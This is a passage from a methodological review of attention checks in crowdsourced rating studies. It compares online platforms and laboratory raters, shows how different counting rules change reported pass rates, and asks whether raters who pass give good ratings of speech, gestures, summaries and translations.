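The workers seemed to read more carefully than the students in general. In the third experiment, participants also did Oppenheimer and colleagues' soda-pricing task. The type of seller affected the workers' prices more than the students' (p = 0.038), which mere skill at spotting attention checks can't explain.

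None of these students were supervised, but supervision evidently doesn't guarantee that people read instructions. A large replication project gave a similar trick question to supervised undergraduates at 19 North American colleges. On MTurk, 94% of people passed. The students did significantly worse at 15 of the colleges, and 87% to 90% of them passed at the other four.

A similar study by Kees and colleagues (2017), however, found no difference between MTurk workers and in-lab participants on such tests, according to Jonell and colleagues.

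The student results may reflect the use of students more than the laboratory setting. Many students take part because a course requires it, and they receive credit however carefully they answer. People who respond to a Facebook post and travel across Stockholm for a cinema ticket probably have a different attitude. The MTurk workers in the 2016 experiments also needed an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 100 approved tasks, while the students faced no such requirement.

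More recently, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared participants on several online platforms with a laboratory benchmark and with AI agents. They found high data quality on some platforms but not on others. Their companion website, Survey Data Quality Lab, describes two of the study's attention checks. In one, participants are told to choose the leftmost or rightmost answer. In the other, they watch a short video that shows four numbers one after another, then type the numbers.

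The video check is closer to the task of rating generated video, because raters have to watch the screen for a while to pass. It is also almost impossible to pass by guessing. But it doesn't require raters to judge what they see, so someone can report all four numbers correctly and still rate gestures carelessly.

Celebi and colleagues recommend first running a short study that is open to many people, then inviting to the main study only those who gave high-quality responses. Raters recruited this way would probably have a high pass rate, but that rate would not represent the platform as a whole because the raters had been selected for quality.

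Larger samples would settle some questions that groups of 24 raters can't. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Quality of Online and Laboratory Participant Pools*, aim for about 200 people per pool in each round of data collection, though their figures were still provisional in June 2026. If nobody in a group of 200 failed a check, the true failure rate would probably be below 1.5%. For a group of 24, that upper limit would be about 12%.

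### Differences between platforms

Pass rates can differ more between two online platforms than Jonell and colleagues found between online and laboratory raters. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave the same survey to about 500 people from each of five sources. The sources were MTurk, Prolific, CloudResearch, Qualtrics and a group of psychology students who took the survey online for course credit. CloudResearch recruits MTurk workers but filters out those it considers unreliable, while Qualtrics is a survey company that recruits through other panels.

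The survey took about eight minutes and contained five attention checks. People also watched one of three sustainability videos, each about 75 seconds long, and later had to pick the description of the one they had seen. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly.

| Item | MTurk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select "strongly agree" | 93.8 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
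| Work out 3 × 4 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 97.7 | 91.7 |
| Recall a colour named in the consent form | 75.8 | 95.8 | 98.6 | 93.6 | 92.8 |
| Leave a text box empty | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Not claim a type of colour blindness that doesn't exist | 88.6 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 93.9 | 98.6 |
| Identify the video | 52.2 | 81.8 | 83.5 | 75.0 | 73.0 |

MTurk workers' pass rate was within about a percentage point of Prolific's on the easiest checks, but 31 points lower on the video question. That question offered three descriptions, so someone who ignored the video would pick the right one a third of the time. If everyone who didn't remember the video guessed, about 28% of the MTurk workers remembered it, compared with 75% of the people on Prolific. A researcher who used only the sum and the empty text box would have concluded that the two platforms were equally good.

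The near-perfect scores in the study by Jonell and colleagues came from a fairly easy check, a message telling the rater to report a video as broken. Groups that score close to 100% on an easy check may still differ on a harder one. The identical pairs were harder and also showed no difference between groups, but attentive people failed them too, so they are a poor measure of attention.

MTurk and CloudResearch drew on the same workforce, but CloudResearch used its list of approved participants and blocked duplicate or suspicious locations. Its participants did almost as well as those on Prolific, and on the video question they were 30 points ahead of people recruited directly through MTurk. Douglas and colleagues did not assign people to platforms at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that vetting matters at least as much as the platform's name.

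Part of the students' low score is probably due to students leaving early rather than to inattention. The researchers kept students who had left the survey early if they had completed at least 30% of it. About 8% of the students left most of the questions about themselves blank, and about 8% failed the check that asked them to multiply 3 by 4. Many of those who failed the check had probably already left. The paid platforms had no such cases because people there had to submit the survey to be paid.

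Douglas and colleagues also counted how many people met a stricter standard. High-quality participants had to pass at least four of the five checks, take at least three minutes, give sensible comments, describe their own data as good and have a unique location, among other things. On Prolific, 68% of people qualified, compared with 62% on CloudResearch, 53% on Qualtrics, 53% in the student group and 26% on MTurk. The total cost per high-quality participant was $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on MTurk. However, nearly half of the MTurk workers shared a location with someone else, so the 26% may reflect duplicate or disguised accounts as well as inattention.

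#### Why the results for MTurk disagree

MTurk workers did very well in the 2016 survey experiments, the 2019 panel comparison and the gesture study by Jonell and colleagues, but poorly in the survey by Douglas and colleagues. The platform may have got worse. Douglas and colleagues cite evidence that the quality of its data had declined since 2015, and Kay (2025) ran a simple preregistered study to demonstrate the problems. Jonell and colleagues also required workers to have completed 10,000 tasks, while Douglas and colleagues required only 100.

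Pass rates also depend on the checks and the exclusion rule. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025) used three attention checks and kept anyone who passed at least two. This rule removed hardly anyone on MTurk, Prolific or Pollfish, a service that surveys people through mobile apps, but it removed between a fifth and a quarter of the people from Qualtrics and from Pollfish's third-party panels. The differences grew when the researchers required people to pass all three checks. MTurk and Prolific looked much the same under the lenient rule, though they had looked very different in the survey by Douglas and colleagues.

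Commercial interests complicate the comparisons. Douglas and colleagues describe a dispute that began when people affiliated with Prolific, including its chief executive, published a study in which Prolific had the best data. Researchers at CloudResearch replied that the Prolific team had switched off many of its quality filters. The team then published the findings again with a second study that used the filters. Douglas and colleagues had no ties to either company, which makes their similar scores for the two platforms more convincing.

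The same caution applies to *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a study of 5,200 people from ten platforms. Platforms that recruit their own participants did better on nearly all measures than those that combine their own participants with others. Marketplaces, which pass on people from many suppliers, did worst. These differences were several times larger than those due to AI use. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, has written that the company's research team ran a comparison of this size. Prolific recruits its own participants, so the ranking favours its business model. But the researchers preregistered the study, which limits their freedom to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

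These studies used surveys, so their percentages don't apply directly to people who rate generated video or speech. They do show that online raters don't have a single pass rate, so a study on a vetted platform doesn't establish the rate for raters recruited through a marketplace.

### Speech ratings from laboratories and crowds

Speech researchers have compared laboratory and online listeners directly, but mostly to see whether the two groups give the same scores. *Towards speech quality assessment using a crowdsourcing approach* (Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues, 2020) describes three such comparisons, which repeated laboratory tests from 2008 and 2013 on three crowdsourcing platforms. The recordings were of human rather than generated speech, with the kinds of faults that telephone networks cause. Each online task had 10 or 15 recordings and one or two trapping questions.

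The researchers report failures for the online listeners only. Their failure counts also combine different checks, and the MTurk figure counts tasks while the other two count people. The last column of the table shows how many conditions still differed by more than half a point after the researchers corrected for an overall shift in the scores.

| Test | Failed a trapping question or sound test | Rank correlation with laboratory | Conditions more than 0.5 points apart |
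|---|---|---|---|
| British English, MTurk | 12 of 1,160 tasks | 0.971 | 1 of 48 |
| German, Clickworker | None of 64 listeners | 0.891 | 6 of 50 |
| American English, Microworkers | 48 of 192 listeners | 0.930 | 9 of 72 |

The 1% failure rate on MTurk came after strict screening. Of 327 applicants, 133 failed a hearing test and seven dropped out of consideration for other reasons. The researchers invited 100 of the remaining 187, and 71 took part. They also discarded 106 tasks because the listener's surroundings or equipment failed a separate test, nine times as many as they discarded for failing the trapping questions and the stereo test combined.

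On Microworkers, the failure rate depended heavily on one badly worded question. To test whether listeners could hear both stereo channels, the researchers asked them to add up three spoken numbers. At first, 141 of 197 people seemed to have failed either this test or the attention check. But many had typed the three numbers instead of their sum, which showed they had heard them correctly. Once the researchers accepted these answers, they removed only 48 people.

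The online and laboratory scores put the faults in mostly the same order, but MTurk listeners were more generous, so an online score of 4 corresponded to about 3.5 in the laboratory. Online listeners also agreed less with one another. The median correlation between one listener's scores and everyone else's was 0.78 online and 0.85 in the laboratory. The lower agreement could come from carelessness or from online listeners using different headphones in different rooms, whereas each laboratory gave all its listeners the same equipment.

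Naderi and colleagues think strict screening explains why the MTurk scores came closest to the laboratory's. The MTurk test also had about twice as many ratings per condition as the other two, which would improve the match even without better listeners. The German test had a perfect pass rate on its trapping questions but the lowest rank correlation of the three. A perfect pass rate was therefore not enough to reproduce the laboratory's scores, but this doesn't show that the checks were useless, since the recordings, languages and screening methods all differed.

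## What moves a pass rate besides attention

Two studies can report very different pass rates even if their raters behave identically, because researchers count different things. Some count passed checks, while others count raters, submissions or the judgements they kept. They also differ on whether a rater who leaves early has failed.

### Counting the same raters in different ways

Suppose 100 people start a speech-rating study. Each task has ten clips to rate and two attention checks, and each person can submit up to five tasks.

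Sixty people submit five tasks each and pass every check. Another 20 submit five tasks each and fail one check. Ten careless people submit one task each and fail both checks in it. The last ten rate five clips and leave before they reach a check.

| What the researchers count | Leaving out people who quit | Counting people who quit as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 780 of 820 (95%) | 780 of 840 (93%) |
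| Submissions with both checks passed | 380 of 410 (93%) | 380 of 420 (90%) |
| Judgements from raters who passed every check | 3,000 of 4,100 (73%) | 3,000 of 4,150 (72%) |
| Raters who passed every check | 60 of 90 (67%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

All eight figures are correct, and they range from 60% to 95%. The share of raters who pass is much lower than the share of checks passed because a rater who fails even one of ten checks counts as a failure. If the exclusion rule allowed one failed check per rater, 80 of the 90 raters who submitted work (89%) would pass.

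*Hey, guess what* gives enough detail to calculate the pass rate with and without the people who didn't finish. Of 341 completed submissions, 332 passed the checks, or 97%. Another 12 people returned the study without finishing and one ran out of time. Counting those 13 as failures lowers the rate to 94%.

The choice can matter far more than that. Webb and Tangney (2022) reported that only 14 of the 529 people in their MTurk survey, or 2.6%, gave valid data, and many readers judged the platform by that figure. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) examined why people were excluded. The largest groups were 193 people who weren't eligible for the study and 136 who failed a quiz about the consent form. Only 16 people failed the attention checks, about 10% of the 156 still in the sample at that point. That 10% doesn't describe MTurk workers in general, because everyone counted in it had already passed the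 earlier filters.

Sometimes it is unclear how much data a failed check excludes. In the user study for *Social Agent* (2025), a model that animates two characters in conversation, each participant answered 48 questions in three equal categories, with attention checks in every category. The researchers excluded "responses failing these checks", which could mean the answer to the check, the 16 answers in that category or all of the participant's answers.

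### From 477 exclusions to none

Two overlapping teams got almost opposite results in 2020 with videos from the same family of gesture models. In the first *Gesticulator* study, 477 of 600 MTurk workers (79.5%) were not included in the data. When Jonell and colleagues compared two of the same models, none of their 72 raters failed more than one explicit-instruction check, and their 24 MTurk workers failed none.

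| | *Gesticulator*, first study | *Gesticulator*, second study | Jonell and colleagues, MTurk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that counted towards exclusion or the bonus | Four spoiled videos or soundtracks | The same, with clearer instructions for reporting faults | Four written or spoken instructions |
| Pay for the session | $3 | $5 | $3.90, plus a $5.50 bonus |
| Answers per session | 104 | 52 | 21 |
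| People | 600 | 70 | 24 |
| Excluded, or failed two or more of these checks | 477 (79.5%) | 43 (61%) | 0 |

The 477 include workers who had technical problems or stopped early as well as those who failed checks, and the researchers give only the total. If 240 of them had technical problems or stopped early, for example, the failure rate among the remaining 360 workers would be 66%.

Still, the gap between the studies is far too large to be due to chance. Jonell and colleagues name two major differences, the type of check and the pay, which rose from about $9 to $28 an hour. They write that pay seems to have a strong effect and that well-paid raters might not need checks. But the type of check and the pay changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

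The studies also differed in other ways. A *Gesticulator* rater answered four questions about each of 26 pairs of videos, about five times as many answers as Jonell and colleagues asked for. Jonell and colleagues also had strict entry requirements on MTurk. They guaranteed only $3.90 of their $9.40 payment, and the guaranteed part works out to about $11.70 an hour, not much more than the $9 an hour in the earlier study.

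The second *Gesticulator* study kept the spoiled stimuli but paid participants more, explained more clearly how to report a fault and asked half as many questions. The exclusion rate fell to 61% and was the same in a third study (31 of 51). Some combination of higher pay, clearer instructions and fewer questions probably helped, but most participants were still excluded.

The two earlier gesture studies that excluded 28% and 43% of their raters both date from 2019. The 28% includes raters excluded because their answers about their impressions were too vague, so even these two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

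#### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could randomly assign raters to four groups, combining one of two types of attention check (spoiled stimuli or explicit instructions) with one of two rates of pay ($9 or $28 an hour). The videos, questions, session length and entry requirements would be the same for everyone. If the type of check matters, explicit instructions should produce fewer failures at both rates of pay. If pay matters, the better-paid raters should fail less often on both types of check.

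A job advertised at $28 an hour may attract different people from one advertised at $9. The researchers could rule this out by advertising the lower rate to everyone and telling half the raters about the higher one just before they start. The extra money shouldn't depend on passing the checks, because the experiment would then test a bonus for passing as well as higher pay.

The four groups would also need a shared measure of attention, such as a few questions about what the character said. Without one, a higher pass rate for checks with explicit instructions might only mean that those checks are easier to pass.

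Because every rater counts in both comparisons, the study would need only about 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of raters who fail. With 20-minute sessions, the raters' pay would total about $2,500. Testing whether pay matters more for one type of check than for the other would take roughly four times as many people.

### Pay

Other experiments on pay give little reason to expect a large effect. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues, 2021) summarises several. Buhrmester and colleagues offered MTurk workers 2, 10 or 50 cents for a five-minute task. The lower offers took longer to fill but produced data of similar quality. Andersen and Lau paid $2, $4, $6 or $8 and found no consistent effect on performance. Aker and colleagues, however, paid from $4 to $10 an hour and generally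 got better results at higher rates.

Buhrmester and colleagues tested pay of up to $6 an hour, and Aker and colleagues up to $10, so neither study can show what happens at $28. Both measured the quality of the work, which may respond to pay differently from a pass rate.

Saravanos and colleagues paid more than $22 an hour, based on their estimate of how long the survey took. They recruited 564 MTurk workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks, a 98% approval rate and "Master" status, Amazon's label for its top workers. Even so, 126 of them (22.3%) failed at least one of three types of check.

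Much of that 22.3% comes from one strict check. Workers rated whether they had paid enough attention and put in enough effort for their answers to be used, and anyone who didn't "strongly agree" with both failed, so a conscientious person who only agreed would have failed too. The other two types of check flagged illogical answers, such as preferring to eat paper rather than fruit, and people who finished too fast. These caught 31 and 27 people, so at least 68 of the 126 failed only the check on their own attention and effort.

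At the other extreme, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, paid about $2 an hour for a task that tested whether MTurk workers could judge machine-written summaries. The attention check, placed with the last of three documents, was a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Of 200 workers, 62 (31%) failed it.

The difference between 31% at $2 and 22% at $22 is not evidence of an effect of pay, because neither study varied pay. The figures are also hard to compare, because one is for a single written instruction and the other is for failing any of three quite different checks.

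The effect of pay also depends on how long the task is. Cuskley and Sulik estimate that Webb and Tangney offered around $6 for a survey that could take 50 minutes, and they aren't surprised that people gave up or rushed. They recommend 5 to 15 minutes for an online survey, with about 20 as a reasonable maximum. Many gesture-rating sessions are longer than that.

### Practice, warnings and bonuses

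Practice can raise a pass rate without making the ratings more useful. A practice check shows raters what a check looks like and how to answer it. This should prevent some honest mistakes, but careless raters also learn what to watch for. Jonell and colleagues cite an experiment by Berinsky and colleagues in which training strongly affected how many online workers passed a check but didn't lead to better data.

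Milkin and colleagues gave all their raters a practice attention question and excluded only two of 103 people, both for failing two or more checks. They had no comparison group without practice, so it is unclear whether the practice kept exclusions low.

Their study weakly suggests that warning people about checks may help them pass. The 52 people who watched clips with sound were told to expect questions about the speech, and none was excluded. Two of the 51 who watched muted clips were excluded, and their instructions mentioned attention questions only as part of the practice. But both exclusions would fall in the muted group by chance about a quarter of the time, and the two groups had different kinds of check.

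Researchers often combine a warning about attention checks with a financial incentive. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* told participants in its instructions that there would be attention checks and warned them about their pay.

A bonus for passing checks, like the one Jonell and colleagues offered, gives raters a reason to notice checks but not necessarily to judge gestures carefully. A rater who guesses what the bonus is for can earn the full amount by watching for instructions and choosing quickly between the videos. Gold stimuli would better reward careful judgment, since a rater who can't spot the checks has to take every item seriously.

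### Screening and experience

Screening can raise a pass rate without changing how anyone behaves. Suppose 20% of a platform's workers are careless, and an approval-rate filter admits 90% of the careful workers and half of the careless ones. The careless share drops to about 12% among those admitted, so a smaller share of workers fails the checks.

Filtering workers by approval record may not work well. Zhang and colleagues required an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks, and 31% of workers still failed. Cuskley and Sulik write that a low approval rate may indicate poor data, but a high one doesn't guarantee good data.

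*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* set a much lower approval-rate threshold, only 80%, yet almost none of its pre-qualified Prolific participants failed a check. The pre-qualification probably did more than the approval threshold to keep failures low. Cuskley and Sulik report a similar effect in their own studies, where using a filtering service and then re-inviting only people who had passed earlier checks cut the share of unusable participants by about a factor of ten.

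Some screening takes place inside the session. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how expectations affect people's ratings of chatbots, participants had to pass a three-question check on what they had just read about the chatbot before they could continue. Any pass rate on later attention checks describes only the people who passed this screening.

Strict experience requirements also select people who have seen many attention checks. Jonell and colleagues cite research suggesting that online workers can learn to pass these checks. That would fit the 2016 experiments, where MTurk workers did far worse on a less recognisable check. A message over a video telling the rater to report it as broken is easy to recognise after the first time, so an experienced gesture rater may pass it out of habit.

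Familiarity with the subject also seems to raise pass rates. In the survey by Saravanos and colleagues, each one-unit increase in experience with the technology described raised the odds of passing every check by 62% (95% confidence interval 24% to 112%). That would lift the overall pass rate of 78% to about 85%. Age, gender and income made no significant difference. People who know a technology may find questions about it more interesting, or they may be more willing to "strongly agree" that their answers are worth using. Something similar could happen with gamers or animators who rate virtual characters, but these results don't establish that.

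### Language and equipment

An attention check that contains text is partly a language test. This is a problem when the task itself needs no language, such as rating silent videos for human-likeness. A rater with poor English might judge the motion well but fail the check because they misread the text.

Several recent studies avoid the problem through recruitment. Nagy and colleagues and Deichler and colleagues accepted only people whose first language was English. This requirement may be unnecessary if the instruction is short, because the laboratory raters in Stockholm passed nearly all of their explicit-instruction checks even though English was presumably a second language for many of them. Content questions are more demanding because raters have to follow the speech itself at the speaker's pace.

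The exclusion rule can make up for some of this. In the user study for *SemGes* (2025), a gesture model, raters watched 40-second clips and had to answer only two of four questions about the topic correctly, so they could miss the odd word and still pass. But if each question had four possible answers, about 26% of people guessing at random would also pass, compared with 0.4% if they had to get all four questions right.

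Equipment affects each kind of check differently. Missing sound mainly affects spoken instructions, and a small screen mainly affects written ones. Spoiled stimuli are a particular problem because a rater with a slow connection or bad speakers may be used to blocky video and crackling sound and not think to report them.

Researchers can't give online raters the same equipment, as they could in a laboratory, but they can limit the differences. Deichler and colleagues admitted only people on desktop computers. Nagy and colleagues use high-contrast text for written checks, and in studies with sound they give each rater two written and two spoken checks.

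### What researchers report

To interpret a pass rate, readers need to know what happened to everyone who started. A short account can be enough, as in this invented example: "Of 120 people who started, eight left early and two had technical faults. Of the 110 who finished, 101 passed all four checks, six failed one and three failed two or more." Readers can then work out the pass rate with or without the people who left, and whether the cutoff is one failed check or two.

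The reader also needs the wording of the checks, the number of each kind and where they came in the session. Researchers should break failures down by kind, because a missed spoken instruction and a disputed identical pair provide different evidence. They should also describe the entry requirements, the pay, any part of it that depended on the checks, and what raters were told or shown about checks beforehand.

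Gesture researchers have often fallen short of this. In *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard*, Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2024) examined 12 recent papers that compared gesture models and found that they rarely described the raters and used attention checks inconsistently. Nagy, Voss and colleagues planned to standardise both the checks and rater recruitment.

Nagy and colleagues later published a protocol that standardised the checks but left recruitment to each research team, though they describe their own recruitment in detail. They paid £5.25 for about 25 minutes. Each rater gets four checks, evenly spaced from 20% to 80% of the way through the session. The message in each check names one of the five answers at random, so a rater who clicks without looking has a one in 625 chance of passing all four. Failing one check removes a rater from the analysis, and failing more than one also means they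 aren't paid.

*Reality Check* recruited 131 people and excluded those who failed an attention check, yet it reports 33 people in each of four conditions, a total of 132. The number who failed can't be worked out from those figures.

The studies below do give enough information to calculate how many people failed under the researchers' own rule.

| Study | What people did | Failed | What counted as failing |
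|---|---|---|---|
| Deichler and colleagues | Rated pointing gestures | 0 of 62 | Missing either of two checks |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Checked facts and solved other tasks | 4 of 424 (0.9%) | Missing one of three checks |
| Milkin and colleagues | Rated gestures | 2 of 103 (1.9%) | Missing two or more checks |
| *Hey, guess what* | Answered questions about what is typical | 9 of 341 (2.6%) | Failing the attention checks |

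These rates are far below the 28% to 80% that gesture researchers excluded in 2019 and 2020. Online raters may have become more attentive, but most of the later researchers also recruited through Prolific rather than MTurk, used stricter or better-tested pools and chose checks that were easier to understand. At least two teams paid well, at £15 an hour for the fact-checkers and about £13.60 for the median rater in the study by Deichler and colleagues. As with the two studies from 2020, too much changed at once to say how much of the improvement is due to attention.

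## Whether raters who pass give better ratings

Researchers exclude raters who fail attention checks because they expect those raters' ratings to be bad. Relying on the remaining ratings also means assuming that raters who pass give good ones. Passing is a weak sign of good ratings, even when failing reliably indicates bad ones, because some careless raters pass by luck or habit and some careful raters are not good at the task.

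### How many careless raters pass

Suppose that 20% of raters are careless, that a careless rater passes a check half the time, and that an attentive rater passes it 98% of the time. Out of 1,000 raters, 100 careless and 784 attentive ones would pass. Bayes' rule gives the careless share of those who pass:

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.98) = 0.113

One check therefore lowers the careless share from 20% to about 11%. With two independent checks, 50 careless and 768 attentive raters would pass both, so the careless share would be about 6%. With four, it would be under 2%.

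A failure is more informative here. Of the 116 people who fail a single check, 100 (86%) are careless. But how informative a result is depends heavily on the share of careless raters in the pool. If only 2% are careless, about 10 careless and 20 attentive people out of 1,000 would fail, so two thirds of the exclusions would be mistakes. If 75% are careless, 60% of the people who pass one check would still be careless.

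The checks also have to be independent for a second one to help this much. Suppose half of the careless raters have learned to scan the screen for large letters and always pass, while the other half always fail. The pass rate among careless raters is still 50%, but a second check of the same kind catches no more of them, so about 11.5% of the raters who pass both are careless. Combining different kinds of check, such as a written instruction and a gold stimulus, should make it less likely that the same careless raters pass both.

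### Ratings from people who fail

Naderi and Cutler used their software, which follows the P.808 standard, to run the same speech listening test on five days, with a new group of about 89 MTurk workers each day. The workers rated 700 clips in five conditions: noisy speech and the output of four models that try to remove the noise. The researchers then separated the submissions that passed a given check from those that failed it, calculated a mean opinion score (MOS) for each condition in both groups, and measured how well the five runs agreed.

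| Check | ICC across runs, submissions that passed | ICC across runs, submissions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gold stimulus | 0.705 | 0.063 |
| Test of the listener's surroundings | 0.685 | 0.451 |
| Headset detection | 0.588 | 0.605 |
| All criteria together | 0.719 | 0.286 |

Average ratings from submissions that failed the gold stimulus hardly agreed from one run to the next, partly because listeners on some days were more generous than on others. When the researchers removed those shifts by subtracting each run's score for the noisy speech, the ICC rose for both groups, but only to 0.281 for submissions that failed, compared with 0.899 for those that passed.

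Naderi and Cutler warn against reading these figures as the exact effect of each filter, because the groups that passed and failed were different sizes. This matters a lot here because the conditions were so similar, with scores that had a standard deviation of only about 0.18 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, an average of 30 ratings also varies by about 0.18 points by chance, which would limit the ICC to about 0.5 even if every listener were careful. A small failed group could therefore explain a good part of the gap.

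The failed submissions still carried some signal. Their condition averages correlated at 0.82 between runs, compared with 0.995 for the submissions that passed. The difference in rank correlation (0.74 against 0.94) was not significant.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about explicit-instruction checks, because only eight submissions in all five runs failed the trapping question, too few to calculate a meaningful MOS. Naderi and Cutler had put a sample trapping question in the training, which they say greatly reduced the number of failures. They still recommend the question because earlier work suggests that its presence encourages people to work more carefully. But rejecting more work doesn't necessarily improve the ratings. In the Crowdee experiment, the trap that led to 46 rejections brought the scores no closer to the laboratory's than the spoken appeal, which led to two rejections.

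It makes sense that a gold stimulus predicts the quality of a rater's other ratings, because it is a small sample of the same task. A listener who hears a bad clip as a good one will fail the check and rate the real clips inaccurately. The result supports excluding the ratings of listeners who fail, even if the cause is poor headphones rather than carelessness.

There is also some evidence from a study of text summaries. Zhang and colleagues measured how well MTurk workers agreed when judging the summaries, with and without the 62 who had failed the written attention check. Leaving those workers out raised the average Krippendorff's alpha from 0.25 to 0.41. The researchers conclude that the workers who failed had not made an honest effort. The rise in agreement is consistent with that, but those workers could also have misunderstood the criteria.

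### Ratings from people who pass

Ratings that pass the filters can agree closely with laboratory ratings. Naderi and Cutler also repeated an older laboratory test, with 200 recordings in 50 conditions of damaged speech. To match the laboratory's 96 ratings per condition, they drew 96 of their own accepted ratings for each condition, and did this ten times. On average, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.954, with a typical gap of 0.24 points on the five-point scale. They didn't run the comparison with the rejected ratings included, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the hearing test, the training and the clear instructions.

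*Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025) shows that passing an attention check can be very misleading in a poor participant pool. Kay gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who read the statements should agree with one and disagree with the other, so their answers should be negatively correlated. The correlations were generally negative on Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect, but nearly all were positive on MTurk.

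Kay then removed anyone who averaged less than two seconds per item, gave the same answer to more than half the items in a row, or missed at least two of four explicit instructions. This excluded 47% of an open MTurk sample and 61% of a sample limited to workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%.

| Sample | People | Contradictory pairs with a significant positive correlation, out of 27 |
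|---|---|---|
| Connect | 100 | 0 |
| Prolific | 100 | 0 |
| MTurk, open | 400 | 26 |
| MTurk, open, after screening | 211 | 18 |
| MTurk, experienced workers | 600 | 26 |
| MTurk, experienced workers, after screening | 232 | 7 |

The drop from 26 to 7 makes the screening look more effective than it was, because a correlation has to be larger to be significant in a sample of 232 than in one of 600. By the cutoff for the full 600, 15 pairs would still have been significant. Most of the other pairs ended up near zero instead of turning negative. For "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", the correlation among experienced workers fell from 0.27 to 0.02, while on Connect it was −0.56. Only the pair about being a Democrat or a Republican became significantly negative.

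Kay's explanation is that careless people don't answer at random. Many stay in one part of the scale, for instance by alternating between "Agree" and "Strongly agree", and so agree with two statements that contradict each other. A rule against identical answers would not catch them, and they might still notice a plain instruction. In a rating study, the same habit would make scores for two unrelated qualities rise and fall together.

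The Bayes example suggests why screening did so little. If most of a pool is careless, many of the people who pass a few easy checks will be careless too. Kay's results are therefore a reason to choose the pool carefully, but they don't imply that people who pass checks on Prolific are also unreliable.

#### Attentive but wrong

Passing an attention check also doesn't show that someone can rate well. Zhang and colleagues asked their 200 workers to judge three summaries on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether everything in the summary was in the article, and compared the workers' answers with the researchers' own. Only 26 workers passed the attention check and made no more than one mistake. Some of the others may have disagreed with the researchers rather than made mistakes, since one criterion, whether a summary captured the most important information, is a matter of judgment.

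Twelve of the 26 then completed a further hour of rating, and eight of those finished a final task in which they compared summaries with a reference summary. They agreed with one another far more than ordinary MTurk workers did, with an alpha of 0.53 compared with 0.08. On a sample of 50 questions, however, their scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with experts' scores (95% confidence interval −0.61 to 0.65). That interval is too wide to show whether the workers were good or bad judges. Their agreement doesn't show it either, because they could have agreed by sharing a misunderstanding.

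*Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a crowdsourced evaluation of long texts that cost almost £800. The researchers filtered participants beforehand, ran several pilots and paid a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be simple and visible. Only 24% of the workers passed. The researchers found the ratings poor and concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for making subjective judgements about long inputs.

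### A human translation in last place

Haq and colleagues had workers rate English translations of German sentences by nine machine systems and one human. The material came from the 2022 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where teams' systems translate the same texts. The filtering was about as strict as any, and only about a fifth of the workers passed the statistical test. Oddly, those who passed still ranked the human translation last, whether they had read the translations or listened to them.

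Readers and listeners both rated all nine machine systems significantly higher than the human translation. The researchers standardised the scores, so that 0 was a worker's own average and 1 was one standard deviation above it. The human translation scored −0.12 among readers and −0.16 among listeners, while every machine system scored at least 0.04 in both groups.

The workers may not have been able to recognise a good translation. Haq and colleagues suggest this, writing that crowd workers struggled to tell human translations from machine output. But the task could also have produced the same ranking. The workers couldn't see the German original and compared each version with a reference translation by another human. Two good translators often choose different words and sometimes different emphases, so a free translation can look less accurate beside the reference than a literal one from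 a machine. Haq and colleagues cite earlier research that found this pattern.

The filter might even make the problem worse. A rater who marks down every departure from the reference would easily spot the damaged copies, but would also mark down a human translation with different wording.

The contest's official crowd ratings, which also relied on a reference, ranked the same human translation sixth of ten. They included 2,100 ratings for each translation, about five times as many as Haq and colleagues had. The human translation's last place in Haq and colleagues' ratings may therefore partly reflect the particular sentences or workers, but neither set of ratings put it near the top.

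#### Taking the reference away

*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) helps separate raters' lack of skill from the effect of the reference. In the 2019 WMT contest, a machine translation from German into English tied with a human one when raters compared both with a reference translation. The machine translation scored 35.9 on a standard measure of shared wording with the reference, and the human translation scored 21.9, so the human translation may have lost points for differing from the reference.

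Toral had people rank the translations against the German original instead. Two professional translators now preferred the human translation to the machine's, by 46% to 34% and 57% to 35%, with the rest ties. This suggests that the reference had put the human translation at a disadvantage. But even without the reference, a third person, who knew German well but was not a translator, preferred the machine's translation by 66% to 19%.

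One non-translator is very little evidence, and the other languages don't show a consistent difference between translators and non-translators. From English into Russian, both groups significantly preferred the human version. From English into German, neither group had a significant preference. None of these people were anonymous crowd workers, so inattention is unlikely to explain the differences.

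Crowd workers who pass checks can also rate human translations above a machine's. In *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) re-examined a Chinese-to-English system whose developers had claimed it was as good as a human. On MTurk, 131 workers made 13,214 assessments, and the researchers kept the half from workers who passed the quality checks. The human translations averaged 80.3 out of 100, significantly higher than the system's 76.5. The researchers followed WMT's usual method on MTurk, so the workers presumably had a reference translation to compare with.

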